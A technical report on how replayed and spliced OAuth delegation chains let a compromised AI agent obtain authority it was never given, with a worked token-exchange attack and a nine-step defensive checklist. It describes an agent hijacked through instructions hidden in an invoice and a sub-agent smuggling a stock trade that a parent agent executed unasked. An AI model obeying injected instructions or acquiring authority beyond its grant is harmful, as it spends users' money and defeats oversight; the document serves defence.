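# Replayed delegation chains in AI agent systems: how the attack works and how to prevent it with parent-token validation

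## Delegated tokens and the confused deputy

When one AI agent hands work to another, it usually also hands over authority in the form of a token, a piece of data that a service accepts as permission to act. The receiving agent can often trade its token for further tokens and pass those on. The sequence of grants from the original user through each agent to the current one is called a delegation chain. In a replay attack on such a chain, an attacker presents the service that issues tokens with either a token taken from one of the agents or a pair of tokens from unrelated delegations. If that service checks too little, it returns a new, validly signed token that grants authority nobody meant to give. Parent-token validation defends against this by having the issuing service examine the parent token, from which the new one would be derived, and record which token came from which.

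The underlying weakness is much older than AI agents. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler that let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write anywhere in its home directory, SYSX, so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One user gave the compiler the billing file's name as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

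Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its licence. The compiler had no way to indicate which authority it was using for which file. Hardy could not blame any line of the code, because the part that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong only when somebody added the licence. Checking file names would not have helped much, since users had good reasons to send output to other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive file in SYSX. A later system call let programs choose between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would write the output using only that capability.

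A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority to do something for a requester who has no right to it. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, breaks this into four conditions: a user lacks some privilege, a deputy holds it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege in response. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example with an AI agent. An employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for all salaries, and the agent, which has access for administrative work, runs the query.

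*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists confused deputies and token theft separately. A confused deputy is an authorized agent that an attacker has steered to an unintended use. In token theft, the attacker copies a credential and presents it from somewhere else. A replayed delegation chain can involve both. The attacker holds a stolen token, and the deputy is the issuing service, which uses its power to sign new tokens at the attacker's request.

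### OAuth roles, tokens and claims

OAuth is a framework for giving an application limited access to a service without giving it the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines four roles. The resource owner is whoever can grant access, often a person. The client is the application that acts for the resource owner. The authorization server authenticates the resource owner, obtains approval and issues access tokens; some sources call it a security token service, or STS. The resource server is the service, such as a payments API, that accepts a token and performs the requested action. One program can fill more than one role, so an agent may be a resource server to the agent that calls it and a client to the next service it calls.

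In the basic flow, the client asks for permission and the resource owner approves. The client then receives a grant and exchanges it at the authorization server for an access token with a set scope (a list of permitted kinds of access) and lifetime. It presents this token with each request. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026) point out in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, a draft that would replace the 2012 standard, that this design is convenient because the authorization server evaluates policy once, when it creates the token, and the resource server can then simply validate the token. But if the authorization server issues a token it should have refused, a resource server that relies on this arrangement will accept it.

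Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The draft instead recommends sender-constrained tokens, which a client can use only by proving that it knows a particular secret, such as a cryptographic key.

Many authorization servers issue tokens in the JSON Web Token (JWT) format. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) defines a JWT as a set of named statements, called claims, in a compact encoding that the issuer can sign. All the claims registered in that standard are optional. But *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Bertocci, 2021) requires access tokens that follow the profile to be signed and to include the first seven claims below.

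| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| iss | the authorization server that issued the token |
| sub | the subject, usually the user whose authority the token carries |
| aud | the intended recipient |
| exp | the time at which the token expires |
| iat | the time of issue |
| jti | a unique identifier for this one token |
| client_id | the client that requested the token |
| scope | the kinds of access the token permits |
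| act | the current actor and, when nested, earlier actors |
| may_act | a party allowed to become the actor for the token's subject |

Under Bertocci's profile, a resource server must verify the token's declared type, issuer, signature and expiry time, and must reject any token whose aud claim does not include that server. None of these checks covers the earlier tokens from which it was derived. A valid signature shows that the authorization server issued the token and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the user wanted it issued.

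### Alice's tokens

The rest of this report uses one example. Alice, who works in accounts, asks a coordinator agent to handle some invoices. At 09:00 she grants it a token, T0, with two scopes, invoices:read and payments:create. The coordinator splits the job between two agents. From T0 it derives T1 for a research agent, with only invoices:read, and T2 for a payments agent, with only payments:create. To have its findings summarised, the research agent derives T3 from T1 for a summariser, again with invoices:read. All four tokens expire at 10:00.

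```
Alice
└── T0  coordinator        invoices:read, payments:create
    ├── T1  research agent     invoices:read
    │   └── T3  summariser         invoices:read
    └── T2  payments agent     payments:create   (aud = payments agent)
```

T0 is the parent token of T1 and T2, and T1 is the parent of T3. T1, T2 and T3 are derived tokens. No token in the tree carries more authority than its parent, a rule known as attenuation. The coordinator has sensibly given the research agent a token that can read invoices but not pay them, so if the agent becomes a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, it has no payment authority of its own to misuse.

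The aud claim in T2 names the payments agent and not the payments API, so an API that follows the rules will refuse T2. To create a payment, the agent has to exchange T2 at the authorization server for a token addressed to the API.

### Delegation and impersonation

The procedure for such trades is called token exchange. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), published as the Internet Engineering Task Force standard RFC 8693, defines it and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the agent receives the user's rights within some limits and is indistinguishable from the user to any service that receives the token. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for the user. If T3 were an impersonation token, the request to the invoice service would appear to come from Alice, and the service's logs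 would contain no record of the summariser.

For agents, the difference is largely about accountability. *AI Identity* (2026) treats an agent that reuses its user's token as an impersonator and describes on-behalf-of tokens as the alternative. These tokens name the user in the sub claim and the agent in the act claim. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same separation. It says a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action. RFC 8693 permits delegation tokens but does not require them, so the authorization server's policy determines whether it issues delegation or impersonation tokens.

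### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the research agent now wants T3. It acts as the client and sends the authorization server a request with these parameters, shown here without their web encoding:

```
grant_type         = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token      = T1
subject_token_type = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
actor_token        = (a token that identifies the summariser)
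actor_token_type   = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
audience           = invoice-service
scope              = invoices:read
```

The subject token identifies the party on whose behalf the client wants the new token. T1 has Alice as its subject, so T3 will too. The actor token identifies the party who will act, here the summariser. RFC 8693 requires a subject token in every exchange but makes the actor token optional. In the RFC's worked examples, a request without an actor token is a request for impersonation. The audience and scope parameters are also optional. A client that lists two services and two scopes is asking for both scopes at both services. A client can also use the resource parameter to give the target's web address instead of a logical name.

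The authorization server validates both tokens and applies its policy. If T1 contains a may_act claim, the server can use it to decide whether the summariser may act for Alice at all. RFC 8693 leaves the validity criteria for particular tokens, and the trust model, outside its scope, so each deployment largely decides what else the server should check, and an attacker can exploit gaps in those checks.

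If the server accepts the request, it returns a short JSON response. The access_token field holds the new token, whatever its type. The issued_token_type field gives the token's format or purpose, token_type specifies how to use it (typically "Bearer"), and expires_in gives its remaining life in seconds, here the time left until 10:00. If the granted scope differs from the requested one, the response must also include the granted scope. The server should return the error invalid_request for a request with an invalid token or one that policy forbids, while invalid_target means that the server will not issue a token for the named service. A successful exchange does not affect T1's validity. It also creates no tight link between T1 and T3, which becomes a problem when someone revokes T1.

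Assume that the authorization server records actors from the start, so that T0 already names the coordinator in its act claim and T1 names the research agent with the coordinator inside. T3 then contains the following, among its other claims:

```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "summariser",
    "act": {
      "sub": "research-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "coordinator" }
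    }
  }
}
```

The outermost act claim identifies the current actor, and the most deeply nested one identifies the earliest. Under RFC 8693, a service that applies access policy must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor; the earlier actors are "informational only". The invoice service can refuse T3 because it does not trust the summariser or because the scope is wrong, but it must not base its decision on the research agent or the coordinator, for example by accepting the summariser only when the coordinator is the earliest actor.

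The nest would be weak evidence in any case, because it captures only the identity of each actor (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*). T3 names the research agent but not T1, so if Alice had given the coordinator two separate jobs that morning, tokens from both could contain the same nest. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds that recording a chain does not narrow its scope, so a server could write an accurate history into a token with far too much scope. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds no consistent profile for representing delegated actors, and *AI Identity* reports that no production-ready standard lets every resource server along a chain of several agents trace authority back to the person who granted it.

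### Why agents make the problem harder

Agents choose their delegates at run time, so, as Gallo notes, the next holder of authority may not exist yet when the previous one finishes its step. An agent that serves several users may also hold tokens from all of them and pick the wrong one. Agents also act on text that other people wrote. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues give the example of an email inbox, which an agent has permission to read and where an attacker can leave instructions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds language models especially prone to following such instructions, because their developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever is prompting them.

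## How a replayed delegation chain yields a new token

At 09:20, twenty minutes after Alice's grant, an attacker takes control of the research agent, perhaps through instructions hidden in an invoice the agent read. The agent holds T1, which lets it read invoices. The attacker wants to make a payment, but the payments API requires a token that has the scope payments:create and names the API in its aud claim. No such token exists yet, so the attacker has to get the authorization server to issue one.

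### From T2 to T4

The agents in this deployment share a log. When the payments agent received its task from the coordinator, it logged the whole request, including T2. The research agent can read the log, and the attacker copies T2 from it. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) on authentication and authorization for AI agents, describes a similar theft, in which an attacker finds an access token in a log file or crash dump and uses it to start a new transaction, say for a larger amount. The draft repeats earlier OAuth advice that resource servers should log a token's identifier or a hash instead of the full token. Logging only T2's jti would have been enough to trace the request without giving the attacker a usable token.

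The attacker cannot use T2 at the payments API, because its aud claim names the payments agent. But T2 can serve as the subject token in an exchange:

```
grant_type         = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
client_id          = payments-agent
subject_token      = T2
subject_token_type = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
audience           = payments-api
scope              = payments:create
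```

Nothing in this request proves that it comes from the payments agent. The client_id parameter is only a name, and this authorization server does not require a secret or a signature to verify it. RFC 8693 lets each server decide whether to accept clients that do not authenticate, but warns that a stolen token can then be "leveraged via an STS into other tokens" by anyone who holds it.

Client authentication is therefore the missing check at this step, but it would not be enough by itself. The research agent is a registered client, so the attacker can log in with the agent's own credentials and present T2. The server also has to check whether the research agent may exchange a token meant for the payments agent, for instance by comparing the client with the party in T2's aud or may_act claim. Jones and colleagues say that client authentication allows further checks on who may impersonate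 or receive delegations from whom, but the RFC does not require them.

Next the server checks T2. The signature is valid, the server itself issued the token, it has 40 minutes left, and nobody has revoked it. If the server enforces attenuation, the request passes that check too, because the requested scope is payments:create and T2 carries exactly that. Attenuation compares T4 with T2, not with the sender's own authority, which for the research agent is only invoices:read. A server could therefore apply the rule to every request and still give payment authority to an agent that the coordinator had deliberately kept away from payments.

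The server then issues T4, which contains these claims among others:

```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "payments-api",
  "client_id": "payments-agent",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "coordinator" }
  }
}
```

The request had no actor token, so this server copied the act claim from T2. A server that treated the request as impersonation would omit the act claim. Either way, the research agent does not appear in T4. Apart from its jti and time of issue, T4 matches the token the payments agent would have received for its own legitimate exchange.

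T4 expires at 10:00 because this server never lets a derived token outlive its parent. RFC 8693 has no such rule and notes only that the old token's expiry may influence the new one's. If the server made every new token valid for an hour and accepted derived tokens such as T4 as subject tokens, the attacker could keep renewing the authority by exchanging the latest token shortly before it expired.

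T2 also remains usable. Under RFC 8693, unless a one-time-use or similar rule applies to that token type, an exchange "has no impact on the validity of the subject token or actor token". When the payments agent exchanges T2 at 09:30 for its real work, the exchange succeeds and the agent notices nothing. The attacker can also keep exchanging T2 for more tokens until 10:00. The server has no record of earlier exchanges. Under a one-time-use rule, whichever party exchanged T2 second would have failed, and the failure would at least have been a warning. However, the rule would also block legitimate repeat exchanges, and an agent that makes several payments may have good reason to exchange the same token several times.

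Finally, the attacker sends T4 to the payments API with a payment instruction. The API makes all the checks that Bertocci's profile requires, and the scope is right. T4 is a bearer token, so the API cannot detect that the research agent sent it. To prevent this, the server would have had to tie T2 to the payments agent's cryptographic key and require the requester to prove it held that key at the exchange. Tying T4 to a key would not have helped, because the attacker requested T4 and could have supplied the key.

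*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem. Service A obtains a token for B, B exchanges it to call C, and C may make another exchange to call D. Each exchange can be valid under the standard, but no standard gives a recipient a way to check the whole path. In Alice's case, only the end of the path is visible to the API, and by then the authorization server has already made the mistake.

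### Replay, splicing and inducement

The trace above shows the replay of a stolen token, in which an attacker presents a single token meant for another party. An attacker can also obtain new authority in two other ways that a defence against replay may not stop.

In chain splicing, the attacker presents a subject token and an actor token that come from different delegations. For example, the research agent could use its own T1 as the subject token and add a credential that identifies the payments agent as the actor. The server may then issue a token that shows the payments agent acting for Alice after a delegation from the research agent, even though nobody arranged that delegation. The research agent was entitled to hold T1, so checking that the client is T1's rightful holder would not catch the splice.

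In the remaining variant, the attacker induces the powerful agent to make the exchange itself. The research agent might include an instruction to pay in the findings it returns. If the payments agent follows the instruction, it presents its own token with its own credentials, so checking the parent token gives the server no reason to refuse. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) reports a vulnerability of this kind from November 2025, called Agent Session Smuggling. A sub-agent hid a stock trade in a routine response, and the parent agent executed the trade without asking anyone.

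An attacker who has stolen T2 can also induce another agent to exchange it. T2's aud claim names the payments agent, so the attacker could send that agent T2 with a payment request, and the agent would accept the token as valid. The agent would then exchange T2 at the authorization server as a legitimate client. Checking who is making the exchange would stop the attacker from replaying T2 directly at the authorization server, but it would not stop this attack.

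### Chhaya's chain-splicing report

Chiradeep Chhaya, who named chain splicing, sent *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* to the IETF's OAuth Working Group in February 2026. Its main example has two users, Bob and a different Alice. Alice delegates to Agent-X, which delegates to Agent-Y. Separately, Bob delegates to Agent-M, which delegates to Agent-N. An attacker controls Agent-X, which holds a token that lets it act for Alice.

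Agent-X now needs a credential that identifies Agent-N. It might find one in a log or elsewhere in shared infrastructure. If the attacker also controls Agent-N, or Agent-N cooperates, Agent-N can log in with its own client credentials and give Agent-X the resulting token, so Agent-X doesn't need to intercept anything. Agent-X then submits the mismatched pair.

```
Alice → Agent-X → Agent-Y      real delegation
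Bob   → Agent-M → Agent-N      real delegation

subject token: Alice, with Agent-X as current actor
actor token:   Agent-N

Alice → Agent-X → Agent-N      in the new token, but never happened
```

In the attack Chhaya describes, the attacker only chooses the inputs. An honest authorization server finds each of them valid, writes the false chain itself and signs it. The report's summary refers to recombining steps from act claims, but the attacker never edits a signed token. Pasting part of one token into another would fail, because the signature covers the whole token.

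Chhaya expected specification authors to reply that OAuth assumes a trustworthy issuer anyway, and answers in the report that even an entirely trustworthy issuer can sign a mismatched pair. The error can also spread when a chain crosses several organisations, each with its own authorization server. A server that receives a token from another trusted server copies the history into the next token, so a second honest server signs the false chain.

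According to the report, the attack works because the server validates the subject token and the actor token separately during the exchange. RFC 8693 does not require the server to check that both belong to the same delegation. The RFC's security section warns that abuse is possible whenever one party receives another's rights, and suggests limiting it with scopes and short token lifetimes, but does not discuss pairing tokens from different delegations.

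According to Chhaya's report, an attacker can exploit the weakness only when all of the following conditions hold:

1. The system uses nested act claims to represent delegation over several steps.
2. At least one intermediary agent takes part in several chains and is compromised, malicious or coerced.
3. That agent can present a subject token from one chain with an actor credential from another context.
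4. The authorization server does not check that the two belong to the same delegation.
5. The resource server or a later service uses the recorded history for more than information, for example to attribute actions in an audit or to decide how far to trust a request.

Condition 2 seems stricter than the attack requires. Elsewhere the report says the agent needs to take part in only one legitimate chain, since it can get the actor credential from an agent that logs in. Condition 4 holds by default, because a server can fully comply with RFC 8693 without making the check.

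The login route also raises a difficulty that the report does not resolve. When the research agent obtained T3 for the summariser, it presented T1 together with a credential for the summariser. That credential only had to identify the summariser, so it did not have to come from Alice's delegation. A splice can look the same, except that nobody authorised the first agent to delegate to the second. The tokens need not contain that information, so a server cannot always detect a splice from the two tokens alone. It also needs a policy or a record of who may delegate to whom.

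Chhaya bases the argument on the text of RFC 8693, and the report describes no test on a running authorization server. The AI systems Claude and Gemini helped with the analysis and with checking it against the specification. The attack follows from what the RFC leaves unspecified, but the claim that a given implementation is likely to be vulnerable is an inference, because the RFC allows servers to apply stricter policies.

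### What a spliced token is worth

In the running example, splicing gives the attacker less than replay does. If the research agent pairs T1 with the payments agent's credential, and the server enforces attenuation, the new token still has only the invoices:read scope. A resource server that bases its decisions only on subject and scope will treat the new token the same as T1, which the attacker already had.

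The attacker gains access only if some policy depends on the actors. Suppose the payments API lets the payments agent create payments on behalf of anyone in accounts, whatever the token's scope. The spliced token would then work, because it names Alice as the subject and the payments agent as the current actor. A policy that checked earlier actors, for example by approving any request that began with the coordinator, could also wrongly grant access.

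RFC 8693's rule against basing access decisions on earlier actors only partly answers Chhaya's complaint. An implementer could be blamed for a policy that considers earlier actors, but the rule does not cover the current actor, which is the false part of a spliced token.

Chhaya gives three scenarios, and the attacker gains more access in some than in others. In one, a release manager's build agent normally delegates to an agent that deploys software to a staging environment. In the splice, the attacker substitutes an agent that rolls back production systems and normally works under an on-call engineer, with extra approvals. Chhaya concludes that the attacker bypasses those approvals. But the release manager's chain has only the scope deploy:staging, so the attacker reaches production only if the authorization server adds scopes to suit the new actor, or if the production system grants access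 based on the actor's identity.

In another scenario, two companies, Acme and Globex, use the same storage platform. A spliced token names Acme as the subject and Globex's analytics agent as the actor. If the platform decides whose data to show from the subject alone, Globex's agent can read Acme's files. That would be a serious breach, but splicing adds little to it, because the compromised agent already holds a token for Acme's data and could copy the files, or pass on the token itself if it is a bearer token. A platform that also checked the actor might even refuse the request because the actor belongs to a different company.

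Similarly, in the hospital scenario, an oncologist's notes agent appears to delegate to a report generator built for radiology, and the report generator may then see cancer patients' records. The notes agent could presumably read those records already, so the splice widens access only if the records system gives the report generator something it would have refused the notes agent.

An attacker can falsify the audit trail without such a policy. If the attacker only uses the spliced token to read invoices, the invoice service records that the payments agent read them, and an investigator starts with the wrong agent. Chhaya stresses this point for organisations under HIPAA, the American law on health information, or SOC 2, an auditing framework for service providers, because they must be able to rely on their logs. Companies may also use the delegation history to establish whether a person was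 involved in a decision, or to flag unusual delegation patterns, and a false chain would mislead them there too.

*AI-Auth* requires audit records to include the agent and the user it acted for, and to be tamper-evident so that later changes show. This does not solve the problem, because a record based on a spliced token is already wrong when the service writes it. Replay has the same effect, since the payments API will attribute T4's payment to the payments agent. If the authorization server had authenticated the research agent and put its name in T4's client_id claim, the API's log could at least have kept one accurate clue.

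### CVE-2025-55241 as a contested precedent

Chhaya's report cites one real incident, a vulnerability in Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, catalogued as CVE-2025-55241. The official record, Microsoft's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), classes it as improper authentication and gives it the maximum severity score of 10.0. Each organisation that uses Entra ID has its own tenant, a separate directory of users and settings. *One Token to rule them all* (2025), by the researcher who found the flaw, explains how a token from a test tenant could have given an attacker the powers of any user, including the top administrators, in almost any other tenant.

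The flaw involved undocumented "actor tokens", which Microsoft's services used when they called one another on behalf of users. Entra ID signed the actor token, and a service such as Exchange then placed it inside an unsigned outer JWT that named the user to impersonate. Anyone who held an actor token could therefore write outer JWTs for different users for 24 hours, and administrators could not revoke the actor token during that time.

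The Azure AD Graph API, an older interface to the directory, also did not properly check which tenant the actor token came from. When the researcher changed the tenant ID in the outer token during a test, the API returned a message that the user did not exist, instead of the expected refusal. Once the researcher supplied the internal identifier of a real user in the other tenant, the API returned that tenant's data. Entra ID assigned these identifiers in increasing order, so an attacker could have found one by trial and error in minutes to hours.

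The researcher reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix three days later. Microsoft found no abuse in its internal telemetry. Customers could do little to check for themselves, because neither requesting actor tokens nor reading data through the API left logs. Changes to a tenant usually produced audit entries, but these combined the impersonated administrator's account name with the display name of Exchange. Someone who did not know about actor tokens would have taken the changes for a real administrator's work.

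Jeff Lombardo, a security specialist at Amazon Web Services (AWS), disputed the comparison on the working group's mailing list in March 2026. Lombardo named the same two causes, the unsigned outer token and the missing tenant check, and argued that neither concerned the link between a token's subject and its actor. Enforcing a signature would have prevented the attack. Chhaya (March 2026) called the objection a "fair point" and accepted that the report had overstated the structural connection.

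The Entra ID attack does seem to differ from a splice, because the attacker wrote the false statement, whereas in a splice an honest server writes and signs it. The two are still similar in a narrower way, since the API accepted an actor token and a claim about a user without confirming that they belonged to the same tenant. The incident is good evidence of how much damage a missing comparison can do, but not that anyone has spliced an OAuth delegation chain in a live system.

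### The dispute over guidance

The larger disagreement was about what the standard should require. Lombardo accepted that Chhaya's cases called for more security guidance but was not convinced that they called for more mandatory rules. RFC 8693 does not specify how a server should check whether Agent-X may delegate to Agent-N, and Lombardo doubted that one method could suit every deployment. A server that issues a token to an AI agent can seldom know which other agents will need authority later, and it may have good reasons to refuse an exchange even when the tokens' claims match.

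Lombardo therefore held that accepting or denying an exchange is the authorization server's own risk decision. Clients could help by sending more context about what they intend to do. Lombardo wanted a standard way to represent chains of actors, but in a separate document and without expecting every server to support it. One reason was privacy, because a full chain provides an audit trail but also discloses past interactions.

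Chhaya's original report had asked specification authors to require a cross-check of the two tokens. The March reply asked for much less: "Just name the attacks." For the few cases with a clear default, it suggested that the standard could also add a recommendation, such as that the server verify that whoever presents a token is among its intended recipients. Chhaya agreed that the complex cases depend on the deployment, but objected that implementers cannot weigh a risk they have never heard of. To Chhaya's knowledge, no mainstream authorization server validated the integrity of delegation chains, and none had left out the check after examining the risk and accepting it.

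The running example gives some support to each side. No general rule could settle whether the research agent may delegate to the payments agent, because that depends on how Alice's company divides its work. Whether the research agent may exchange T2 is much easier to decide, because T2's aud claim names a different agent. If the server authenticated its clients, the check that Chhaya proposed as a default would have stopped the replay that produced T4.

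Lombardo and Chhaya both suggested continuing the work in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, a draft by Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025) on how agents obtain authorization to act for users. Dissanayaka had already told Chhaya that the missing link between the two tokens was a real gap, but warned that nobody could list every possible delegate in advance. But the draft expired on 26 February 2026, the date on Chhaya's report.

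In March, Sweeney made a separate request about the draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (*AI-Auth*; Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). *Comments on draft-klrc-aiagent-auth-00* (Sweeney, 2026) asked for the draft's security section to address splicing explicitly. Sweeney noted that the draft's main protection against stolen tokens, a short-lived token tied to one transaction, would not help, because the false claim enters when the server issues the token. The security section of the July revision, which Lombardo co-wrote, does not mention splicing and states that the security considerations of the specifications it builds on apply in full. By September, an IETF working group on identity for software services had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version.

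## Checking an exchange request before issuing a derived token

RFC 8693 already lets an authorization server refuse any exchange that its policy forbids, so the server does not have to wait for the working group to settle that dispute. The nine steps below are one such policy. The server runs them in order and refuses the request at the first failure. In these steps, the actor is the party that the actor token identifies or, if the request has no actor token, the client.

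1. Authenticate the client, with a secret or preferably a signature from a registered key. This stops a thief who has only a copied token.
2. Verify the subject token and any actor token, including the signature, issuer, type and expiry time. This stops forged, altered and expired tokens.
3. Confirm that the parent token and the original grant are still active. A valid signature cannot show this, so the server has to look it up. The check stops an agent from trading a revoked token for a fresh one.
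4. Match the subject token's aud claim to the actor, and confirm that the client is that actor. This stops an agent from exchanging another agent's token, or from pairing its own token with another agent's credential.
5. Check that the may_act claim or an equivalent policy permits the delegation. If the client wants a token for another agent, the policy must cover that agent too. This stops an agent from bringing in a delegate that nobody approved.
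6. Require a scope no wider than the parent's, and a target service that the original grant covers. This stops an agent from gaining authority through the exchange.
7. Set the new token's expiry no later than the parent's. This stops an agent from prolonging its access.
8. Refuse a delegation chain longer than a fixed limit. This stops an attacker from overloading services with very long chains.
9. Record the new token, its parent and the client. The record stops no attack at the time, but without it the server cannot find the token later to revoke it.

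Client authentication comes first because steps 4 and 5 depend on the client's identity. It also prevents an anonymous caller from using error messages to learn whether a stolen token still works. Writing the record in step 9 and issuing the token must succeed or fail together, because a crash between the two would leave a working token with no record on the server. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) similarly requires that an error during the first exchange after user consent not leave a partly completed grant.

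Step 6 covers the target as well as the scope because each service decides what a scope name means. If a payroll API also used the name payments:create, an exchange could keep T2's scope and still produce a token for a service that Alice never meant to authorize. A client may also omit the scope parameter, in which case the server must keep its default scope within the parent's scope.

### The request for T4 and a legitimate request

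The request that produced T4 gave payments-agent as its client_id but included no secret or signature. It now fails at step 1.

The attacker can try again by logging in as the research agent and presenting T2. This request passes step 1 because the research agent's credentials are genuine, and it passes steps 2 and 3 because T2 is authentic and Alice has not revoked anything. At step 4 the server refuses the request because T2's aud claim contains the payments agent, while the actor is the research agent. Alice's company also learns from the refusal that the research agent has a token it should never have held.

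Suppose the attacker also found a credential for the payments agent in the log and adds it as the actor token. T2's aud now matches the actor, so a server that compared only those two values would continue. But the client is still the research agent, so the request fails step 4, which requires the client and the actor to be the same party. If the attacker instead presents T1 and asks for payments:create, the aud check passes, but the server refuses the request at step 6 because T1 carries only invoices:read.

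At 09:30 the payments agent makes its own request. It signs in with its registered key and presents T2, asking for the scope payments:create at the payments API. T2 and Alice's grant are both active. T2's aud is the payments agent, which is both the client and the actor in this request, and company policy lets this agent act for Alice. The requested scope is the same as T2's, and the grant covers the payments API. The server normally issues tokens for 60 minutes, but T2 expires at 10:00, so the new token gets 30. Its chain has two actors, the payments agent and the coordinator, which is within the limit of four. The server records the token and returns it with expires_in set to 1800 seconds.

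A check on the finished token could not have distinguished it from T4. A request also passes all nine steps if the attacker tricks the payments agent into making it.

### Why the server needs both aud and may_act

The aud comparison comes from messages sent in February 2026. Dissanayaka, who co-wrote the on-behalf-of draft *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, was evaluating a rule that the subject token's aud must match the actor token's sub. Chhaya called this "the right primitive" but wanted the server to enforce may_act as well.

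The server may have put the same may_act value, naming the payments agent, into every token it derived from T0, including T1. If it checks only may_act, the research agent can pair T1 with the payments agent's credential, and the server will accept the splice. If T1, like T2, names its holder in its aud claim, a server that also checks aud will refuse the splice, because T1's aud names the research agent.

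If the server checks only aud, the research agent can present T1 in its own name and ask for a new token addressed to the payments agent. The check passes because T1 is the research agent's token. The new token's aud names the payments agent, so the payments agent can exchange it and pass the check too. Chhaya calls this an upstream delegation splice and was more worried by it than by any other case, because the malicious agent gets the server to produce the mismatched token. The server can prevent it only with a rule about who may delegate to whom.

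The two checks together do not identify the job, because tokens from two of Alice's jobs could have the same aud and may_act values, as well as the same act claim. To tell the jobs apart, the server needs a link from each token to its exact parent.

The may_act claim also can't express some policies. Jones and colleagues define it as a single object that identifies one party, so T1 could not name both the research agent and the summariser without an extension. The server may do better to keep the policy in its own records. Lombardo, in the March reply to Chhaya, mentioned work at the OpenID Foundation on having the authorization server consult a separate policy service on such questions.

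The OAuth Actor Profile, the draft by McGuinness, accepts the may_act claim as one possible basis for permission, alongside a pre-registered grant, a consent record or a policy rule. The server must establish the actor's identity by other means, because may_act specifies who is allowed to act but doesn't identify who is making the request. The server must also leave the claim out of the new token, because copying it would extend a permission for one exchange to every later token.

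The RFC notes that may_act sometimes needs an issuer as well as a sub member, although McGuinness describes it as having only sub. A server that accepts tokens from several organisations should compare both the issuer and sub, because two organisations may well each have an agent called payments-agent.

### What the aud comparison costs

Dissanayaka's rule compares aud with the actor token and would accept a stolen T2 with a stolen credential for the payments agent. The default that Chhaya suggested in March compares aud with whoever presents the subject token and would accept the research agent's own T1 with that same stolen credential. Step 4 makes both comparisons, so an agent can exchange only its own token and only in its own name.

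This also blocks a request that the research agent made in good faith. To obtain T3, it sent T1 with a credential for the summariser, but T1's aud does not include the summariser. Under step 4, the research agent would have to request a token addressed to the summariser, and that request would have to pass the check in step 5. The summariser would then exchange that token for one that the invoice service accepts. This requires an extra exchange but gives the company a clear decision about each delegation.

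McGuinness's Actor Profile avoids this drawback because it does not compare aud with the actor, and it treats a difference between the actor token and the subject token's current actor as normal. When an exchange adds a new actor, the server must decide under its own policy whether that actor may act for the subject. The research agent could therefore get T3 in one exchange, but the server would also accept a splice if its policy considered only Alice and the payments agent, and not who requested the exchange.

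The profile makes it harder for the attacker to find a usable credential, because the server must reject any actor token that contains an act claim. When the payments agent holds a token on Alice's behalf, the token's subject is Alice and the agent appears only in the act claim, so the token cannot serve as proof of the agent's identity. The attacker would need a credential issued directly to the payments agent.

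### Missing, shared and ambiguous audiences

If T2 had no aud claim, the server would have nothing to compare. Chhaya argued for making the claim mandatory in delegation chains, but the weaker default Chhaya proposed in March applies only "when aud is present", so it would accept a token without the claim. A server that follows the checklist should refuse the token instead. Bertocci's profile already requires the claim, so this should affect few correct clients.

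Lombardo preferred to leave this question to the general guidance on JWTs, and quoted a draft of it. Under that draft, an issuer whose tokens go to several applications must include aud, and a recipient must reject a token whose aud does not name that recipient. Read literally, this rule would prevent most token exchange, because the authorization server receives T2, which does not name it. McGuinness addresses this directly by stating that the server must not reject an access token merely because its aud names another party. But the Actor Profile does not say that this other party should be the actor.

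A token may also list several audiences. If T2 listed both the payments agent and the research agent, the attacker's request would pass step 4. Chhaya wanted any token used in delegation to have a single audience, while Lombardo would again leave the choice to each server. A single audience seems the better default where agents have different powers, because issuing a second token adds little overhead and sharing one removes the separation between the agents.

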